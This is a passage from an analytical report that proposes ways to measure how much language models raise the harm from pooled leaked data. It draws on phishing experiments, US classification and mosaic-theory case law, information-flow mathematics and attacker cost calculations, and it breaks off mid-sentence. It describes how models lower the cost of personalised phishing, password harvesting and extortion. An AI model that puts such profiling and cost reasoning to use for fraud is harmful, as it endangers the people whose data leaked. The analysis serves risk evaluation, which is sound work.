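The researchers estimate that each step up in personal detail raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%. Odds are the probability of opening the link divided by the probability of not opening it, so the share of people opening it rises by a smaller percentage than the odds do. Over all three steps, that share rose by 11 percentage points, or about a third. Only the level that included a colleague and a project clearly differed from the lowest. Adding someone's duties to their name and job title had no measurable effect.

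This result is the most relevant to leaked company files, which name many colleagues and projects that an outsider would struggle to find on the web. A message that mentions the right colleague also suggests that the sender belongs to the same circle. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites an older experiment in which information about people's social connections raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. If relationships are what convince people, Joan's staff list could be more useful to a fraudster than a long record of her shopping, because it names her manager.

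Among people who decided not to open the link, the share who would report the message fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%. An employer that receives fewer reports may take longer to warn the rest of its staff, so personal detail could help an attack even when the recipient doesn't fall for it.

Participants also explained what they found convincing or suspicious, commenting favourably on personal detail 220 times and unfavourably 109 times. One person received a message about lesson plans but didn't write any, and another's message mentioned an events team that the employer didn't have. Participants had supplied the facts about themselves, so the model presumably invented many of these wrong details to fill out the story, and even accurate leaked data would not prevent such mistakes.

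Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used a model to generate 17,916 messages based on the public Instagram posts of 200 users. For ethical reasons, they did not send any of the messages, and instead had 70 people who were not the targets rate a selection. On a suspicion scale from 1 to 5, the model's messages averaged 2.75, compared with 4.44 for real phishing messages. Ordinary office emails scored about 3, so the raters found the model's messages no more suspicious than those.

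Much of this advantage could come from better writing. The researchers' automated check classified the language as natural in only 51% of the real phishing messages, but in nearly all of the model's. The raters also couldn't tell whether a detail was true, so a wrong guess about someone's holiday would have seemed as convincing to them as a right one, whereas the actual target would have noticed the mistake at once.

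Profiles contained an average of eight or nine names of people, places and other specific things, but each message used only one or two personal details, and the model made up most of the rest. Most of the useful information came from a user's first few posts, and posts after the tenth added little. A criminal who already has a few good facts about someone may therefore gain little from collecting more of the same kind.

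### How errors limit the value of leaked details

A simple calculation shows why adding detail can make an attack less successful. Suppose each detail is correct with probability a, errors are independent, and a single wrong detail reduces the click rate to 1%. If a message with k correct details has a click rate of r, the expected rate is

aᵏ × r + (1 − aᵏ) × 1%.

The table assumes that each extra correct detail helps a little less than the one before. All the figures are invented.

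| Details in the message | Click rate if all are correct | Expected rate if each is 80% reliable | Expected rate if each is 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 13% | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 15% | 8.2% | 13.0% |
| 4 | 16% | 7.1% | 13.2% |

When details are 80% reliable, the click rate peaks at two details and falls with a third. When they are 95% reliable, it is still rising at four. A model could therefore make leaked data more harmful by discarding doubtful facts, even if it found no new ones. A model that filled a profile with plausible guesses could make the data less harmful.

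Leaked data becomes less reliable with age, mainly where it describes the present. If Joan's manager left in the summer, a message in his name will make her suspicious. Facts about the past remain true, so an old password can still show Joan that the sender knows something private if she recognises it, as several of Hunt's subscribers did. An attacker could also check leaks against one another, for instance by looking for the manager's name in a more recent document. This form of aggregation would improve accuracy without adding any detail.

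None of these experiments used leaked data, and correct leaked details might be more persuasive than public ones. Anyone can find out that an academic has published a paper, so a stranger who mentions it proves very little, but most people would expect only their employer to know about an internal project or an unpaid invoice. Click rates from messages based on web searches could therefore understate the effect of leaked details.

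### Clicks, losses and other attacks

A click does not necessarily harm the victim. The victim may still have to enter a password, and the attacker may have to get past a second login check and find something worth stealing. Personalisation that doubles the number of clicks will double losses only if the additional clicks are as likely as the others to lead to a loss.

People who click on a personalised message may be less likely to go on to enter a password. In the Braunschweig experiment, someone who clicked on the password notice would expect to enter a password next, but someone who clicked on a conference invitation would probably expect to read about a conference and would find a request for a university password odd. The 14 recipients of model-personalised messages who answered a question about their motives rated curiosity highest. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, about three-quarters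 of the comments on what a message asked people to do were unfavourable, and several participants treated any request to confirm a password as a sign of fraud.

The most frequent attacks also aren't the ones that cost each victim the most. Francia and colleagues cite FBI figures in which phishing and similar deceptions make up a large share of complaints, while business email compromise has the highest median loss. In that kind of fraud, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier, often to get a company to make a payment. One message to Joan about a real invoice might cause more damage than hundreds of clicks on conference invitations. It would also depend more on leaked facts, such as which supplier is due to be paid and who approves the payment.

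Other attacks use leaked facts differently, so the results for email may not carry over to them. In an account takeover, the attacker needs a password or the answer to a security question, and a computer checks whether it is right. A wrong answer may lock the account or trigger an alert, but if it does neither, the attacker can try another without the victim noticing. More candidate facts then help the attacker, even if most are wrong.

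An extortionist threatens to expose the leaked material itself. A victim can dismiss a vague claim that someone has compromising files, but not an accurate quotation from one of them. Finding the most damaging document among thousands could therefore matter more than writing a persuasive message about it.

A fraudster on the telephone can adjust to the victim's reactions. If Joan sounds puzzled by the name of her manager, the caller can apologise for an out-of-date list and mention her old password instead. A fraudster who makes the same mistake in an email can't correct it within that email. Stale records may therefore protect people less from callers than from emails.

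## How governments judge that a compilation is more sensitive than its parts

Officials who decide whether to release government records must judge in advance whether a set of records would help an enemy more than the same records would one at a time. They have nothing to count, unlike researchers who measure the success of phishing emails by clicks. American officials and judges have argued about such judgments for more than 50 years, and parts of their reasoning also apply to leaked data.

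### The American rule on compilations

American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Classification by compilation means treating a collection as secret although each item in it is not. The order permits this only if the collection "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets two conditions:

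1. The relationship itself meets the ordinary standard for classification.
2. The individual items do not already reveal it.

Under the ordinary standard for classification, the government must own, produce or control the information, and the information must concern one of eight subjects, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weaknesses in infrastructure. An authorised official must expect its release to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified. Officials may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

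The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) explains how military officials should apply the rule. They should not classify a compilation merely because it brings a lot of information together, unless they can explain the damage its disclosure could cause. The combination has to reveal something new. By this standard, the intelligence agency's telephone directory that database researchers argued about would be classified only if it revealed something specific, such as the size of the staff.

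The department applies similar reasoning to its own classification guides, which list what is secret about a project. Even an unclassified guide is not for public release, because its entries may point to critical information when read together.

The order was still in force in August 2026. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, describes the order as the source of the system's rules. On the same day, ISOO (2026) issued new appeal procedures under the order. The detailed regulations in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal rules, still follow the order section by section. Reform is under discussion, and the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists overclassification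 among the board's main concerns but mentions no replacement for the order.

### A deployment pieced together from three records

Suppose an army base holds three unclassified records. A clinic's schedule shows yellow fever vaccinations for all 140 members of an engineer company in the first week of March. A housing list shows that the company's rooms will be empty from 20 March. A purchase form lists 140 French phrasebooks to be delivered to the company by 15 March.

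Anyone who reads all three records can infer that the company will probably leave around 20 March for a French-speaking country with yellow fever. This new relationship between a unit, a date and a region concerns military plans. The damage is easy to describe, since an enemy could prepare to attack the company when it arrives. No single record reveals the plan. The vaccinations suggest a tropical destination but no departure date, and the rooms might be empty only because the base is repainting them. An official could therefore classify the three records as a set and leave each one unclassified.

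Small changes to the example would change the result:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The purchase form mentions a deployment to Gabon on 20 March | One item already reveals the plan, so the official should consider classifying the form itself |
| The army has already announced the deployment | The relationship is no longer secret, so it is hard to describe any further damage |
| The housing list is missing | The date becomes vague, and an official with significant doubt should not classify the rest |
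| The set also includes 5,000 purchase forms for office chairs | The set is much larger, but the chairs add no new relationship |

The rule ignores how hard the relationship is to notice. A clerk might file all three records without seeing it, an analyst might find it in a day, and a language model that read every file on the base might find it in minutes. The official would give the same answer in each case. Ignoring effort is sensible if the likely enemy is a foreign intelligence service with plenty of analysts, but it means the rule can't measure aggregation uplift.

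The Department of Defense's manual has a long list of questions for officials, including whether a military capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence". The same line includes a question about quantum computers, and the manual gives no method for answering either. Other questions on the list are easier to use, such as whether the information has revealing connections with material that is already public, and whether classification could protect it effectively and for how long.

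Classification is of limited use once information has leaked. Under the manual, the responsible official must reconsider the classification after a leak. The information may no longer be sensitive, or so many people may have seen it that further protection is unrealistic. In rare cases, it may have become more sensitive. The official must also assess the damage and consider countermeasures, such as changing the plan that leaked. In the example, the army could send the engineers a month later, which would make the three records misleading.

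### Mosaic theory in the courts

The Freedom of Information Act lets people request records from federal agencies, but agencies can refuse to release properly classified information, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains. Agencies have often defended such refusals with mosaic theory, the argument that individually harmless pieces of information can be harmful when combined.

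Mosaic theory can apply in more cases than the rule on compilations. The official at the army base, who applies that rule, has all three records and can check what they reveal together. Under mosaic theory, an agency may withhold a single record that is harmless on its own because an enemy might already have the others.

In an early case, *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the CIA asked the courts to make Victor Marchetti, a former officer, submit his writing about the agency for review before publishing it. A federal appeals court largely sided with the agency. The judges reasoned that a fact that seems trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone with "a broad view of the scene". They also doubted that courts knew enough about foreign intelligence to review secrecy decisions well.

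*Halkin v. Helms* (1978) shows more clearly how a harmless fact could become revealing when combined with others. Opponents of the Vietnam War sued to find out whether the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their messages. The agency had searched international communications for names on watchlists, which included about 1,200 Americans. One of the agency's two surveillance programmes was already partly public, so a lower court let that part of the case continue. The appeals court stopped that part because nobody had revealed whose messages the agency had obtained.

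A foreign government that had corresponded with a protester would know which communication links it had used. If the NSA confirmed that it had read that protester's messages, a seemingly minor disclosure, the government could infer that the NSA was monitoring those links. It could also infer that a link was probably safe if the NSA denied reading the messages. The court compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of seemingly innocent pieces. Without the information, the protesters could not prove their case.

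The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two campaigners had asked who carried out research for MKULTRA, a CIA programme on controlling human behaviour. The court let the agency withhold the researchers' names under a separate law that protects intelligence sources. It also let the agency withhold the names of some universities and other institutions, because a knowledgeable observer might use them to identify the researchers. An institution and a research topic can together serve as a quasi-identifier.

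Presidents have also changed how far the classification rules allow such arguments. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order let officials consider the damage an item might do "either by itself or in the context of other information". The current order's rule on compilations is narrower because it requires officials to find a particular relationship in a particular set of records.

### Pozen's criticism and the government's reply

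David Pozen made the best-known criticism of these cases in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted that enemies assemble fragments, but objected that courts have let agencies make this argument without identifying the missing fragments, showing that anyone has them, or explaining what the combined information would reveal. He described highly speculative mosaic claims as "unfalsifiable" in theory and "unimpeachable" in practice. In more than 30 years of Freedom of Information cases, he found only one court that had rejected such a claim.

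A near-perfect record could mean that agencies brought only good arguments, or that judges accepted bad ones. If the claims are too vague to test, the record can't show which explanation is right.

Vague claims also make it easy for governments to withhold too much, because almost any record could be part of a larger picture. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration refused to release the names of people detained during the investigation. Officials argued that a full list could show al-Qaeda how the investigation was progressing, even if each name revealed little. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 2003. It is plausible, because a complete list also shows who has not been detained. But detainees could tell their families and lawyers about their detention, so al-Qaeda may have had other ways to learn the names that mattered to it.

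The government replies that judges have too little information. A judge sees one request and a few documents, while an agency knows its own secrets and has studied what its enemies look for. This is a good reason to listen to the agency, and the Supreme Court relied on it in *Sims*, but it is a weaker reason to accept a vague claim. The agency's information is also incomplete, because it usually has to guess what an enemy has collected. It could also tell a judge in private which secret it is protecting and which records would expose that secret.

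Appeals inside the government are slow. ISOO reports that more than 1,200 cases are waiting for the panel that hears final appeals, over half of them because agencies missed their deadlines. An official's questionable judgment about a compilation can therefore stand for years before anyone reviews it.

Warnings about AI and leaked data can have the same weakness if they don't specify the other data or the harm. The deployment example is easier to test, because it names the records and what they would reveal. An evaluator could give the records to several people and count how many work out the plan.

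### Practical obscurity

In the classification and mosaic cases, officials mostly ask what a capable enemy could learn and give little weight to how much effort it would take, but some American privacy cases depend on that effort.

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists wanted the FBI's summary of the arrests and convictions of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. Much of the information in such summaries is public, but it is scattered among courthouses and police stations across the country. The FBI had gathered it into summaries on more than 24 million people.

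The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the journalists. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find through a diligent search and a computerised summary held in one place. Information has "practical obscurity" if it is available but so hard to gather that few people will bother. The court decided that Medico had a privacy interest in the practical obscurity of his records.

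The FBI's summary would fail the test for classification by compilation even if arrests were a matter of national security, because it reveals nothing beyond what is in the local records. It only saves people the trouble of searching them. A breach search service does something similar, and a language model might do the same with a dump of company files.

Practical obscurity is fragile because it depends on the tools people have. A court can stop the FBI from handing over its summary, but if software later makes it easy to search every courthouse's records, anybody can compile a new one. Practical obscurity also provides much of Joan Tranter's protection from misuse of her employer's leaked files.

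### Cheap tracking and the Fourth Amendment

The US Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police often need a warrant to search. Traditionally, following someone on public roads did not count as a search, because any passer-by could see the same journey. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court considered whether this still held when police used a GPS device to track a suspect's car for 28 days.

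Before United States v. Jones reached the Supreme Court, an appeals court had ruled that tracking a suspect's car for a month was a search, because a month of journeys reveals habits that no single journey does, and no passer-by would see every journey. The Supreme Court agreed that the tracking was a search, but the majority relied on the fact that the police had physically attached a device to the car. Five of the nine justices also expressed concern about long-term tracking itself, in two separate opinions.

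One of those opinions, by Justice Samuel Alito, was largely about how much work surveillance takes. Alito argued that before computers, people's privacy depended mainly on how hard it was to watch them for long. Having two officers at a time follow the car around the clock for 28 days would have taken 1,344 hours of police work. The police would rarely devote that much labour to one suspect, but a GPS device requires almost none.

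*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended the idea to telephone records. Investigators had obtained 12,898 location points from a phone company, covering 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's movements. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search and that the government would generally need a warrant for it. In the Court's opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that such tracking is easy and cheap compared with traditional methods.

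Orin Kerr had already argued against this approach in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts normally examine each step of an investigation separately. If they consider the steps together instead, they must decide how many amount to a search, and Kerr saw no principled way to do so. They would have to decide whether the limit is a day or a month, whether ten days of GPS tracking and ten days of phone records count as twenty days, and whether the count restarts after a break. Kerr thought judges should keep the traditional method, and that legislators were better placed to regulate new kinds of surveillance.

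The Supreme Court's decisions support Kerr's point about this difficulty. Alito was sure that four weeks was too long but did not say where the limit fell. In *Carpenter*, the court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, and left open whether a shorter period might be allowed. Seven days was the length of one of the investigators' requests, and the court did not find that a person's movements become revealing at that point.

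Anyone who wanted to label collections of leaked data "safe" or "dangerous" would face the same problem. There is no exact number of facts at which a profile of Joan becomes dangerous. Legislators can choose a threshold anyway, as some data laws do with numbers of records. An evaluator has an easier task than a judge, because measuring uplift doesn't require a threshold. The evaluator can simply report how many more people an attacker could profile with a model, or how many fewer hours the work would take.

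### RAND's test of public datasets

After September 2001, American agencies removed maps and other data from their websites for fear of helping terrorists. The government's mapping agencies asked RAND, a research institute, how to decide what to restrict. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), John Baker, Beth Lachman and colleagues first considered what an attacker would need to know, then checked whether federal data supplied it. They used three tests:

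- **Usefulness.** Would the data help an attacker choose a target or plan an attack?
- **Uniqueness.** Could the attacker easily get the same information elsewhere, including by visiting the site?
- **Social benefits and costs.** Would the gain in security from restricting the data outweigh the loss to the people who use it?

The team identified 629 datasets at 30 agencies and departments. Very few passed even the first two tests:

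| Result | Share of datasets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful to an attacker | Under 6% | At most 37 |
| Useful and not easily available elsewhere | Under 1% | At most 6 |
| Essential to an attack | 0% | 0 |

The second test made a large difference because many sites are visible from the road, and companies, local governments and textbooks publish much of the same information. Attackers can also choose among many targets, so they seldom depend on one dataset. Removing a useful map may therefore inconvenience emergency planners and local residents without stopping an attack.

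These figures are the researchers' judgments, and nobody tested them by trying to plan an attack with and without the data. The figures also describe datasets individually, so they can't show how many would become useful when combined. The 629 datasets form 197,506 possible pairs, too many for a team to study closely. A language model could screen them all, which might help an agency find a dangerous pair before releasing the data, or help an attacker find it afterwards.

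Leaked data would probably fail the uniqueness test less often than maps do, because a visitor can see a power station from the road but can't see who approves payments at Joan's firm. An evaluator should still check public sources, other leaks and the personal files that criminals sell. Nobody can restrict data that has already leaked, so the question about social cost applies instead to limits on what a language model will do with personal records, which could also affect honest users who need to sort files and match names.

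### Questions for an evaluator

An evaluator can take three questions from these rules and cases. The first, from the rule on compilations, is what new relationship the compilation reveals. The answer should be a statement that someone could check, such as "the person who uses this mobile number works in accounts at this firm".

Pozen's criticism shows why the evaluator must also ask which adversary would benefit. The description of the adversary should include what they already know, because a fact that one adversary needs may be useless or already known to another. For example, a fraudster who has only the three leaks and an afternoon to search may learn something that a fraudster who used to work at the firm already knows.

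The remaining question is whether the adversary could learn the same thing another way. RAND's uniqueness test checks whether the information is available from other sources. The idea of practical obscurity suggests also checking whether the adversary could extract it from the same source by other means, and how much work that would take.

For Joan, the answers might look like this. The last finding supposes that her employer's leaked files include a memo about payments.

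| Finding | Does it need several records? | Could a fraudster learn it without a model? |
|---|---|---|
| A J. Tranter works in accounts | No, the staff list is enough | Yes, by ringing the switchboard |
| The owner of Joan's mobile number works in accounts | Yes, the shop's table and the staff list | Perhaps, but the match is uncertain |
| Joan can approve payments of up to £5,000 while her manager is away | No, one memo is enough | Only by finding the memo among thousands of files |

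An official applying the American rule would not treat the last finding as a compilation, because the memo is enough to reveal it. But that finding may be the most valuable of the three to a fraudster, and it counts towards the uplift if nobody would have found the memo without a model.

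## Defining and calculating aggregation uplift

Comparing a fraudster who has a language model with one who doesn't shows how much the model adds, but not how much of that depends on combining leaks, because a model can also help a fraudster who has only one leak. To separate the two effects, an evaluator has to vary both the data and the tools.

### Four cells

This example uses invented figures for 1,000 people in Joan Tranter's position, whose details appear in several leaks. An attacker has either one leak or all of them, and uses conventional tools with or without a language model. The figures below show how many people are expected to lose money in each of the four cases.

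| | Conventional tools | With a language model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leak | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Pooled leaks | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Added by pooling | 2 | 5 | 3 |

If H stands for expected harm, aggregation uplift is

[H(pooled, model) − H(pooled, conventional)] − [H(single, model) − H(single, conventional)]
= (9 − 3) − (4 − 1) = 3.

The model adds six victims when the attacker has pooled data. It would add three of those even without pooling, perhaps by writing better messages. The other three depend on having both the model and the pooled leaks. Working down the columns also gives three, since pooling adds five victims with a model and two without.

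This formula is a proposal, not an established measure. Statisticians call this kind of difference an interaction and routinely calculate it in experiments that vary two things at once. Applying it to leaked data requires decisions that affect the result.

One choice is what counts as a single source. Suppose a model finds the memo about Joan's payment limit among 40,000 of her employer's files. If the whole dump counts as one leak, the model's success also raises the one-leak figure, which the formula subtracts. If each file counts as a source, an attacker with one random file would almost never have the memo, so the discovery counts as uplift. Counting files seems better for a dump, because much of its danger comes from having so many files together. An evaluator should state the choice and publish all four figures, so readers can also see the total of six.

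With separate leaks, the single leak should be the most useful one, because an attacker limited to one would choose it. Using a worthless leak instead would bring both figures in the top row close to zero and move the uplift towards six.

The uplift can also be negative. Suppose conventional tools produced one victim from separate leaks and four from pooled leaks, while a model produced four and five. The uplift would be (5 − 4) − (4 − 1) = −2. This could happen if the model inferred from one forum post what a conventional attacker needed two leaks to establish. The model would still do harm, but pooling the leaks would add less to that harm than it does with conventional tools.

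### Additive and ratio scales

In the table, the model triples the number of victims when the attacker has pooled leaks and quadruples it when the attacker has only one leak. The model's effect is therefore smaller for pooled leaks on a ratio scale but larger on an additive scale, and both calculations are correct.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, discuss the same choice for the chance of guessing a secret. Ratios can mislead, since raising that chance from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ multiplies it by 2³⁰⁰ but leaves it negligible. Differences can also mislead, since rises from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and from 0.4 to 0.7 both add 0.3, though the first seems far more serious.

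The additive scale is better for public harm because three more victims add the same harm whatever the starting point. It is also less sensitive to small errors in the lowest figure. If conventional tools produced two victims from one leak instead of one, the model's multiple for a single leak would fall from four to two, which would reverse the comparison with pooled data. The additive uplift would only rise from three to four.

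Ratios are more useful for applying a result from one setting to another. Suppose Joan's firm starts ringing suppliers back before paying them, and this stops 80% of the fraud in every cell. The additive uplift falls from 3 to 0.6, while the multiples of three and four stay the same.

### What a leak is worth to an attacker

Researchers in quantitative information flow, the study of how much a system reveals about a secret, have a formal way to value a leak. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage, which compares the best an attacker can do before and after seeing some data. It uses these quantities:

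- x is a possible value of the secret, and π(x) is its probability before the attacker sees the data.
- w is a guess or action, and g(w, x) is what the attacker gains from it if the secret is x.
- y is something the data might show, and C(x, y) is the probability that it shows y if the secret is x.

The attacker's best expected gain before seeing the data is

V(before) = max over w of Σₓ π(x) g(w, x).

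Afterwards, the attacker can choose a different action for each possible y, so the best expected gain is

V(after) = Σ over y of [max over w of Σₓ π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x)].

Additive g-leakage is V(after) − V(before). The multiplicative version uses the ratio of the two.

Suppose one of four people at Joan's firm can approve payments, and a fraudster can ring one of them. Ringing the right person brings £1,000, while ringing anyone else costs £400 because the firm raises the alarm. With no data, a call has an expected gain of ¼ × £1,000 − ¾ × £400 = −£50, so the fraudster is better off not ringing and V(before) is zero. A leaked file then shows which of two offices the right person works in, and each office has two of the four people. A call now has an expected gain of ½ × £1,000 − ½ × £400 = £300. Because V(before) is zero, the additive leakage is also £300 and the ratio is undefined.

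The gain function can model attacks that allow several guesses, such as account takeovers, or attacks in which a partly correct guess is useful. But g-leakage measures the attacker's gain rather than the victims' losses, which H measures. For example, an extortionist who publishes someone's medical records after failing to get a ransom does a lot of harm without gaining anything.

### Two records that reveal nothing alone

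In the clearest case of pooling, each record is useless without the other. Suppose two records each contain one random bit, and the secret is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| First record | Second record | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only one of the two records still has a 50% chance of guessing the secret, but the two together reveal it. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats this as the standard example of synergy, since the records give zero bits of information separately and one bit together. Leaked tables can come close to this case, as with the separate lists of names and salaries that worried database researchers.

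An evaluator therefore can't score each leak separately and add up the scores. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) derives limits on a combined system's leakage from the leakage of its parts, assuming that once the secret is fixed, one part's output doesn't affect the other's. Exclusive-or breaks that assumption, because if the secret is 1, the second record must be the opposite of the first.

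Strong synergy also doesn't imply any uplift from a model. If H is the chance of learning the secret bit, it is 0.5 with one record and 1 with both, whichever tools the attacker uses, so the uplift is (1 − 1) − (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If the lists of names and salaries share a staff number, a database query can join them as well as a model can.

### Why the budget has to be fixed

The formula for g-leakage has no term for the work of reading. It assumes that an attacker who has the data immediately sees the best action. By that measure, 40,000 stolen files reveal Joan's payment limit as soon as somebody downloads them, even if nobody opens the memo. A model that reads the files can therefore add to the measured leakage only by bringing in outside knowledge.

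In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with intercepted enemy messages in code. In standard information theory, the messages contain the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them, but they are almost useless to anyone else. Xu and colleagues instead measure how much the data improves an observer's predictions when the observer can use only certain methods. By this measure, processing data can create usable information, as decoding a message does.

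Their approach suits leaked data better, because it can give the same files a different value for an attacker with keyword search and an attacker with a model. But it specifies only which methods an attacker can use, not what they cost. A patient person could read all 40,000 files, so human labour can in principle find almost anything a model can. Lermen and colleagues say a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues their models used to identify people, and that the models matter mainly because they cost less. Aggregation uplift therefore comes mostly from lower costs, and the four figures are comparable only if every attacker has the same budget for labour, computing and data.

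The budget can determine which tool performs better. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool for detecting sensitive data found just over 300, with a precision of almost 70%, for $1.50. A language model found more than 600 with a precision above 95%, but processing the emails with the cheapest suitable models cost roughly $60 to $100. On a budget of $1.50, the model could have processed about 2% of the emails and might have found around a dozen passwords, far fewer than the conventional tool.

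Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model was worth its higher price if a password was worth more than $0.40, assuming that removing false matches cost nothing. They use 2025 prices and note that a small model was already 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 and found passwords more accurately.

The model's advantage was larger on documents that conventional tools handle poorly. In 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, a model found 708 genuine social security numbers, while conventional text recognition followed by a search tool found 142. People could have found the rest by reading the collection, but at a minute a page and $12 an hour, that would have cost nearly $17,000. An evaluator with a small budget would therefore conclude that only the model could do the job, but one with a very large budget could pay human readers and might find little difference.

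### When a target is worth attacking

As with reading an infostealer log, attacking someone for money pays only if

success probability × value > cost.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, applies this condition to ordinary internet users. The average gain has to include failed attempts, and the cost has to include finding victims and turning access into money. The failures and these costs are easy to underestimate. For example, banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with thousands of bank passwords may still depend on finding people willing to pass the money on. If those people are scarce, finding more passwords will add little to the harm.

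Herley distinguishes attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. Sending a generic message to twice as many people costs hardly any more, but researching twice as many people costs about twice as much, so Herley classes spear phishing as an attack that doesn't scale. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. A dog's name might occasionally give access to a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

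According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, targeting therefore pays only when a few people are worth much more than everyone else and the attacker can see who they are. Joan may be worth a lot to a fraudster, but nothing in the shop's customer table shows it.

Herley calculates how good the attacker's information has to be. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker makes a profit only if at least one attack in 20 reaches such a person. The attacker then needs a sign that is

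(1/20) / (1/10,000) = 500

times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. That is a demanding standard. By Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

A language model could help the attacker by making attacks cheaper or by finding better signs. If each attack cost a tenth as much, one success in 200 would be enough, and the sign would need to be only 50 times as common. By reading more leaks, the model could also replace a weak sign, such as "works in accounts", with a much stronger one, such as "works in accounts, can approve payments and has a manager who is away this week". Herley assumes that gathering such information costs little compared with the attack itself. With a large dump, reading may be the main expense, so a model could save the attacker more by reducing it.

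### The cost of a click

The Braunschweig phishing experiment provides real costs for part of this calculation. Czybik and colleagues estimate that a model-written message cost $0.03, and 10.0% of these messages drew a click. The person who wrote messages by hand spent seven minutes on each and got clicks from 24.2%. At an assumed wage of $12 an hour, those seven minutes cost $1.40. The cost per click is then:

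- with a model, $0.03 / 0.100 = $0.30
- by hand, $1.40 / 0.242 = $5.79

Clicks on the model's messages were about 19 times cheaper. The human writer was a senior researcher, who would normally earn much more than $12 an hour. At $30 an hour, the human-written messages would cost $14.46 per click. The wage would have to fall to about 62 cents an hour for the two methods to cost the same.

The $0.03 covers about $100 for renting a graphics processor and $20 for web searches, spread over 4,010 messages. It leaves out the work of building the system. If a programmer spent 200 hours on that at $50 an hour, it would add $2.49 per message, and the handwritten ones would be cheaper. Spread over a million messages, the same work would add one cent per message. The model's cost advantage therefore depends on attacking many people or getting the software from someone who already has it.

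An attacker who can write to each person only once may prefer an expensive message that works more often, despite the model's low cost per click. The attacker could also send a generic message, which costs almost nothing and drew clicks from 5.9% of comparable staff. The table shows the most profitable choice depending on how much a click is worth to the attacker. It uses the $12 wage and counts clicks as a share of delivered messages, so the model's click rate is 10.4%.

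| Value of a click | Best choice without a model | Best choice with a model available |
|---|---|---|
| Under $0.67 | Generic (5.9%) | Generic (5.9%) |
| $0.67 to $7.65 | Generic (5.9%) | Written by the model (10.4%) |
| $7.65 to $9.93 | Written by hand (24.2%) | Written by the model (10.4%) |
| Over $9.93 | Written by hand (24.2%) | Written by hand (24.2%) |

In the third row, the model would reduce the number of clicks, because the attacker would save money by replacing a skilled writer with a less persuasive system. Few criminals can hire unlimited skilled writers at $12 an hour, so the model's range is probably wider in practice, and better models would widen it further. The second row shows the more important change, in which people who used to receive generic messages now receive personal ones.

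These figures fill only part of the four-cell table, because Czybik and colleagues didn't compare one source with several.

### How cheaper attacks reach more people

Cheaper attacks make more people worth attacking, but the extra victims are mostly less valuable. Suppose 100,000 people each have a 0.5% chance of falling for an attack. If each attempt costs $1.40, only victims worth at least $1.40 / 0.005 = $280 meet the attacker's condition. At $0.03 per attempt, the minimum is $6. The values in the table are invented.

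| Value of each victim | Number of people | Worth attacking at $1.40? | Worth attacking at $0.03? | Expected victims if attacked | Expected takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | 5 | $25,000 |
| $200 | 9,000 | No | Yes | 45 | $9,000 |
| $20 | 90,000 | No | Yes | 450 | $9,000 |

The number of victims rises a hundredfold, from 5 to 500, while the attacker's takings rise by only 72%, from $25,000 to $43,000. An estimate of harm should include both figures, especially since losing $20 matters more to some people than losing $5,000 does to others.

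*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) makes a similar argument about extortion. Gangs have favoured large organisations partly because each attack needed skilled staff, and automation could make smaller victims profitable. One complete run of the paper's prototype cost about $0.70 in model fees. That excludes the cost of negotiating with the victim and laundering the payment, so the total cost of an attack would fall by less.

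So far, this explains why a model would lead to more attacks, but not why it would make pooling more harmful. For that, the attacker has to decide whether reading additional leaks about someone is worthwhile. It is worthwhile if

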